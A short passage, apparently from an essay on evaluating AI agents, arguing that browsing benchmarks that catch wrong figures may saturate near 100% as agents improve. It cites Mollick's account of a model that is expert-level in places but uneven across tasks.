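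Lookup tests may also become less informative as agents improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found that the model, which he used before its release, often worked at an expert's level but fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. He writes that these weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. Browsing benchmarks detect wrong figures. If the best agents rarely return one, they will all score close to 100%, and the differences that matter to an economist will lie in work the benchmarks don't cover.
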